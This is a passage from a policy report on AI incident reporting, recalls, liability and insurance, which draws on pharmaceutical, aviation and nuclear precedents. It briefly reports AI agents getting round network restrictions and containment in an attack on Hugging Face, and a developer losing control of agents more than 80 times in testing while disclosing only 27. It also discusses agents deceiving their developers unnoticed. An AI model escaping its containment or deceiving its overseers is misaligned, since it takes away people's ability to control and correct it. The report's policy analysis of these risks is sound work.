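Most side effects go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts therefore compare proportions of reports. Suppose 40 of 2,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, or 2 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent of reports about all other drugs. This fourfold difference is a reason to investigate, though it could have a cause other than the drug, such as publicity that prompted more doctors to report.

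This method works best for rare, distinctive injuries. It is much weaker when a drug raises the rate of an already common illness, as Vioxx did. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, 0.4 per cent of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out.

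The FDA could not order a new warning, and it did not agree on one with Merck until April 2002. Then a trial of about 2,600 people tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on a placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other complications of blood clots. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after the first trial was published.

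David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the extra risk seen in trials to national prescription numbers, so the figure is approximate. Joseph Ross and colleagues later combined Merck's placebo trials and found that the danger had been statistically detectable by June 2001. In 2007, Congress let the FDA order label changes and further studies.

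AI could also increase harms that are already common. If a model helped criminals commit slightly more fraud, no victim's report would show that the model was the cause. Investigators would have to compare fraud rates or search the developer's records of how people used the model. Developers have an advantage here over drug companies, which cannot look up what happened each time someone took a pill.

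### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, and the plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of such near misses from across the industry. NASA runs it because pilots feared that the FAA would use their reports to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

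Without this protection, a pilot who reports a mistake risks suspension for a report that mainly benefits strangers. The researcher Michal Tamuz found that pilots sent in more reports after the FAA introduced software in the 1980s that automatically detected when aircraft flew too close together. Pilots who thought the software had detected their mistake had more reason to claim the protection. The number of reports can therefore rise without flying becoming more dangerous.

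*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) suggests that aviation and clinical trials keep information reliable by combining incident reporting with compulsory disclosure and independent audits. A reporting scheme for AI could protect an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test. Companies should get less protection than individuals because, unlike a pilot on board the aircraft, they can profit from risks that fall mostly on others. But California's lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face may make companies more reluctant to volunteer information, so some limit on using their reports against them could be worthwhile.

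### What AI developers must report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a weapon or a cyberattack
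- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this substantially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
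| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Can the public read it? | No, only anonymised summaries | No, only anonymised summaries | Generally no |
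| What officials can do | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Order a repair or withdrawal, and impose fines |

The reporting deadline was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The definition of a reportable incident may matter more, because three of the four kinds require actual harm, whereas Waymo had to recall its cars over a defect that had hurt nobody. The attack on Hugging Face killed no one, so it would probably count only as deception, and lawyers could dispute whether agents that get round network restrictions are deceiving anyone. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

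New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. This helps little if staff see the warning signs but do not understand them, as at OpenAI in May. Both states also require companies with less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents, but exempt them from the laws' fines for failing to do so.

Like California, New York requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use before any harm occurs. Summaries of these risks are normally due every three months, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Members of the public can report incidents too.

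The European definition is broader but does not fit models well. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, meaning models set up for particular uses. It is therefore unclear when a failure of the underlying model counts as a serious incident. The Code of Practice adds some details, such as a two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

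An incident report filed with one state may not reach other states that face the same danger. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing could start quickly because New York's law lets its AI office pass reports to other government bodies, and the office is part of the state's financial regulator. But New York can exempt the reports only from its own public records law, so other states would need similar exemptions, or the office would have to remove sensitive details before sharing.

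### What a recall cannot undo

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it more completely than a car maker can recall a car. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it had become too flattering. Anthropic withdrew Fable just as quickly. Regulators could require developers to keep an earlier version ready so that a withdrawal does not leave customers without a service, but this would not help if the earlier version had the same flaw.

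A developer cannot recall a model once others have copies of its weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. A regulator could ask cloud companies to refuse to run a dangerous model, and could warn likely targets. Those steps would slow some users, but a determined attacker could run the model on private hardware.

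Early warning is especially valuable after model weights are stolen, yet California and New York require developers to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. By then, the thief may have made many copies. The European Code of Practice is better on this point because it calls for developers to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. The states could copy that rule without giving anyone new powers over models.

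### Learning from near misses

Aviation and medicine became safer partly by learning from accidents that were frequent enough to reveal patterns and small enough for society to survive. If a single AI accident could kill millions, regulators would have to learn from near misses instead.

Suppose that three independent safeguards stand between an AI agent and a disaster, and that each fails one time in ten. The agent gets past all three in one attempt in 1,000. It gets past the first two and stops at the third in nine:

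0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

On average, nine such near misses will occur for every disaster, but the disaster still has a one in ten chance of coming first. An aviation regulator might accept those odds for one type of accident, since it could investigate the crash and prevent the next one. The same odds would be unacceptable for a lasting loss of human control. If one cause could disable all three safeguards at once, there might be no near miss before the disaster.

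Near misses are also more useful when they share causes with the accident regulators want to prevent. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Similarly, thousands of reports about chatbots giving bad advice would not help much in judging whether an agent could escape its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face is more informative because it exposed weaknesses in containment and monitoring that could also contribute to a more serious incident.

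Even good incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed, such as an agent deceiving its developer. Developers could look for these failures by keeping records of their agents' actions and searching them again whenever better monitoring tools become available.

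## Liability and compulsory insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has told it how. Liability law creates this incentive without a licensing agency, because victims bring the cases. It works much less well when the harm could cost more than the company is worth.

### How courts decide who pays

Most American accident claims rest on negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison: a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that isolating a test network properly costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million break-in from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is:

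(0.03 − 0.01) × $500 million = $10 million

A developer that skipped the precaution would be negligent under this test.

A company can be liable for carelessness even if it follows common industry practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radio receivers. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry some legal weight. A court could find a developer careless for ignoring them even if its competitors ignored them too.

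Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A manufacturing defect affects only items that differ from their design, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect affects every item, and in many states the victim must show that a safer design was practical. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

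Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so most flaws in AI models would count as design defects. An outsider would struggle to prove that a safer design existed, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Warnings do little for people who never use the model. American courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide, but the ruling does not bind other courts.

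### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose documents. It must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. A developer stays liable for flaws that it introduces through later updates or fails to fix with a security update.

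Even so, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face in July. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. A company can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would probably protect a developer testing a model internally outside Europe. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers are likely to rely on this defence when a model does something unexpected, although member states can remove it for some products.

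Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and some left little time. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved its bill only in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, victims cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. They have to hope that judges can interpret the old law in line with the directive, or sue the state for being late.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law and raised the question of who should pay for harm during testing.

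### When liability works better than rules

In 1984, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell set out when society should rely on liability and when on safety rules. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose the cheapest way to reduce them. It also costs less to run, since courts act only after harm has occurred. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or could expect to escape a lawsuit because the harm would be hard to trace. Shavell concluded that many risks should be controlled by both.

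Developers know far more than officials about their own models, which is a reason to rely on liability. But the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any developer can pay, and if a criminal used a model to build a weapon, victims might never learn which model was used.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's award "judgment-proof". Suppose that a firm worth $50 billion runs a 0.1 per cent risk each year of causing $1,000 billion in harm. The expected harm to society is:

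0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year

The firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

Society would gain from spending up to $1 billion a year to remove this risk, but the firm's owners would spend no more than $50 million. Suppose the firm could halve the risk for $200 million a year. This would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the owners only $25 million, so they would refuse. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth more than $400 billion. Alphabet, at trillions of dollars, is worth more than that, but most AI start-ups are not. A large company could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes hold the parent responsible.

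Liability does not work for the largest harms. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring or hear a lawsuit, so the threat of one adds nothing to the incentive developers already have from their own wish to survive. Much the same would be true of a lasting loss of human control.

### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Manufacturers and utilities were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has extended it several times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

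The Act now provides two layers of money. Each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance, a figure that has applied since January 2024. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is:

$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

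This is also the cap on liability. Congress has promised to consider further help if the damage exceeds it, but victims have no guarantee of full payment. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove negligence. The operator's cover also extends to its suppliers, so victims do not have to work out whether a supplier's faulty valve or the operator's faulty procedure was to blame.

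The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the accident at Three Mile Island, well within the limits. After the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, the plant's operator has paid more than 10 trillion yen (over $60 billion) in compensation, and needed government support to do so. A similar accident in the United States would exhaust the American pool several times over. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. It also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because the industry does not pay for damage above the cap.

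Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, proposed in 2024 that developers accept a similar bargain, with strict but limited liability for the worst accidents and compulsory insurance. A shared second layer of coverage would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. However, there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If eight developers had to supply $100 billion between them, each would owe $12.5 billion after a competitor's accident. Careful companies might reasonably object unless they had some power to make the others take care too.

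Kierans and colleagues would also copy the nuclear liability rule that an operator who fails to protect its plant can be liable for what intruders do there. They think AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm when others misuse their systems. This would give developers a strong reason to guard their model weights.

### Can anyone insure against an AI catastrophe?

Compulsory insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident would charge reckless developers more, inspect their safeguards or refuse to cover them. Developers that document their safety work well might benefit. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said such records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

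Insurance would have to cover very large amounts. In the example above, the $50 billion firm would need another $350 billion of cover before the $200 million precaution became worthwhile, even if the insurer noticed the precaution and cut the premium to match. According to the insurance broker Aon, the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital in total at the end of 2024, and they also need that money to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

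Pricing is just as difficult. With no past catastrophes to learn from, an insurer would have to guess whether the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent or a hundred times smaller. AI losses could also arrive all at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of users on the same day.

Insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude some AI claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These changes mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but if insurers are reluctant to cover a faulty chatbot, they are unlikely to offer hundreds of billions of dollars of cover for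 a pandemic.

The government could cover the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so in 2002 Congress agreed to share the cost of future attacks and required insurers to offer cover again. A public guarantee for AI would need a fee that rose with each developer's risk. Otherwise, taxpayers would subsidise the most dangerous companies. To set that fee, however, officials would have to price the same risks that insurers could not.

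In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed making developers strictly liable by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. He prefers this to negligence because a negligence case usually depends on whether the company skipped a particular precaution, and courts rarely ask whether it should have built the system at all.

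Weil would also use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A court cannot collect after a catastrophe, but it can charge the developer for the risk when a smaller, related accident comes to trial. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe worth $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose, too, that it carries a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. The punitive damages for that accident should be:

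$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

A developer that expected this bill would take the full $1 billion into account before the release. But if the chance of the smaller accident were only 1 in 50, the damages would have to be $50 billion, which is everything the firm in the earlier example owns. Weil therefore wants compulsory insurance as well.

Punitive damages are an ingenious way to make companies pay for near misses, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. American law also restricts these awards. Courts normally grant them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. In 2007, it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A legislature might avoid some of these limits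 by charging developers a fee for risk instead, but officials would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

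OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That may be true, but the tugboat owners made a similar defence.

California is not suing for negligence or a defective product. It relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to:

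80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalties were that large because the company had distributed so many misleading documents. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost the company more than the attack itself. A court order requiring OpenAI to make its testing safer might matter more than either, since the judge would in effect be setting a safety rule for the company.

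Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's claims include negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could influence a chief executive who would otherwise leave shareholders to pay any damages.

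Several members of Congress want clearer rules for such cases:

- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues describe it.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
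- The Senate draft that Stan reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies.

The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. If the final text makes this liability strict, a victim would only have to show that the developer's model caused the damage, not that the developer was careless. The clause would do less about a catastrophe unless Congress also required insurance. Supporters of the Hawley-Murphy approach argue that liability would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties could reach managers whose company cannot pay damages, but they might also discourage engineers from writing down their worries.

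### Should obeying the rules protect a developer?

American courts usually treat compliance with government safety rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, since many rules are only minimum standards. Companies often argue that compliance should protect them from lawsuits entirely. Medicines and medical devices show when stronger protection makes sense.

Charles Riegel was badly injured when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. The FDA had approved the device after a detailed review, and Medtronic could not change the design without the agency's permission. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocked his claim against Medtronic. In 1996, the Court had allowed a similar suit over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled a device already on sale, without examining whether the design was safe.

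Drug companies get less protection. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm after a clinic used a risky method to inject her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The FDA had approved the label, which mentioned the danger, but Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. In 2009, the Supreme Court let her keep an award of more than $6 million. Two years later, it blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because those companies must copy the original label and cannot change it themselves.

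Michigan went further in 1995 and barred most lawsuits over any drug that the FDA had approved. When Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, Michigan's patients were largely left out. The state repealed the law in 2023.

Frontier developers do not yet have a good case for immunity, because they write their own safety frameworks and no agency decides whether a model is safe enough. They can also add safeguards at any time without permission, as Wyeth could with its label. Even a licence of the kind proposed in the MONITOR Act should protect a developer only against claims about dangers that the regulator had examined in the same version of the model. Under the EU directive, which is stricter still, breaking a safety rule can count against a company, but obeying one is a defence only if the rule itself made the product defective.

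A limited reward for compliance could still be useful. New Jersey and several other states shield makers of FDA-approved drugs from punitive damages but not from ordinary compensation, and a company loses this protection if it withheld important information from the FDA. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to show a regulator their worst test results, and victims could still claim for their losses.
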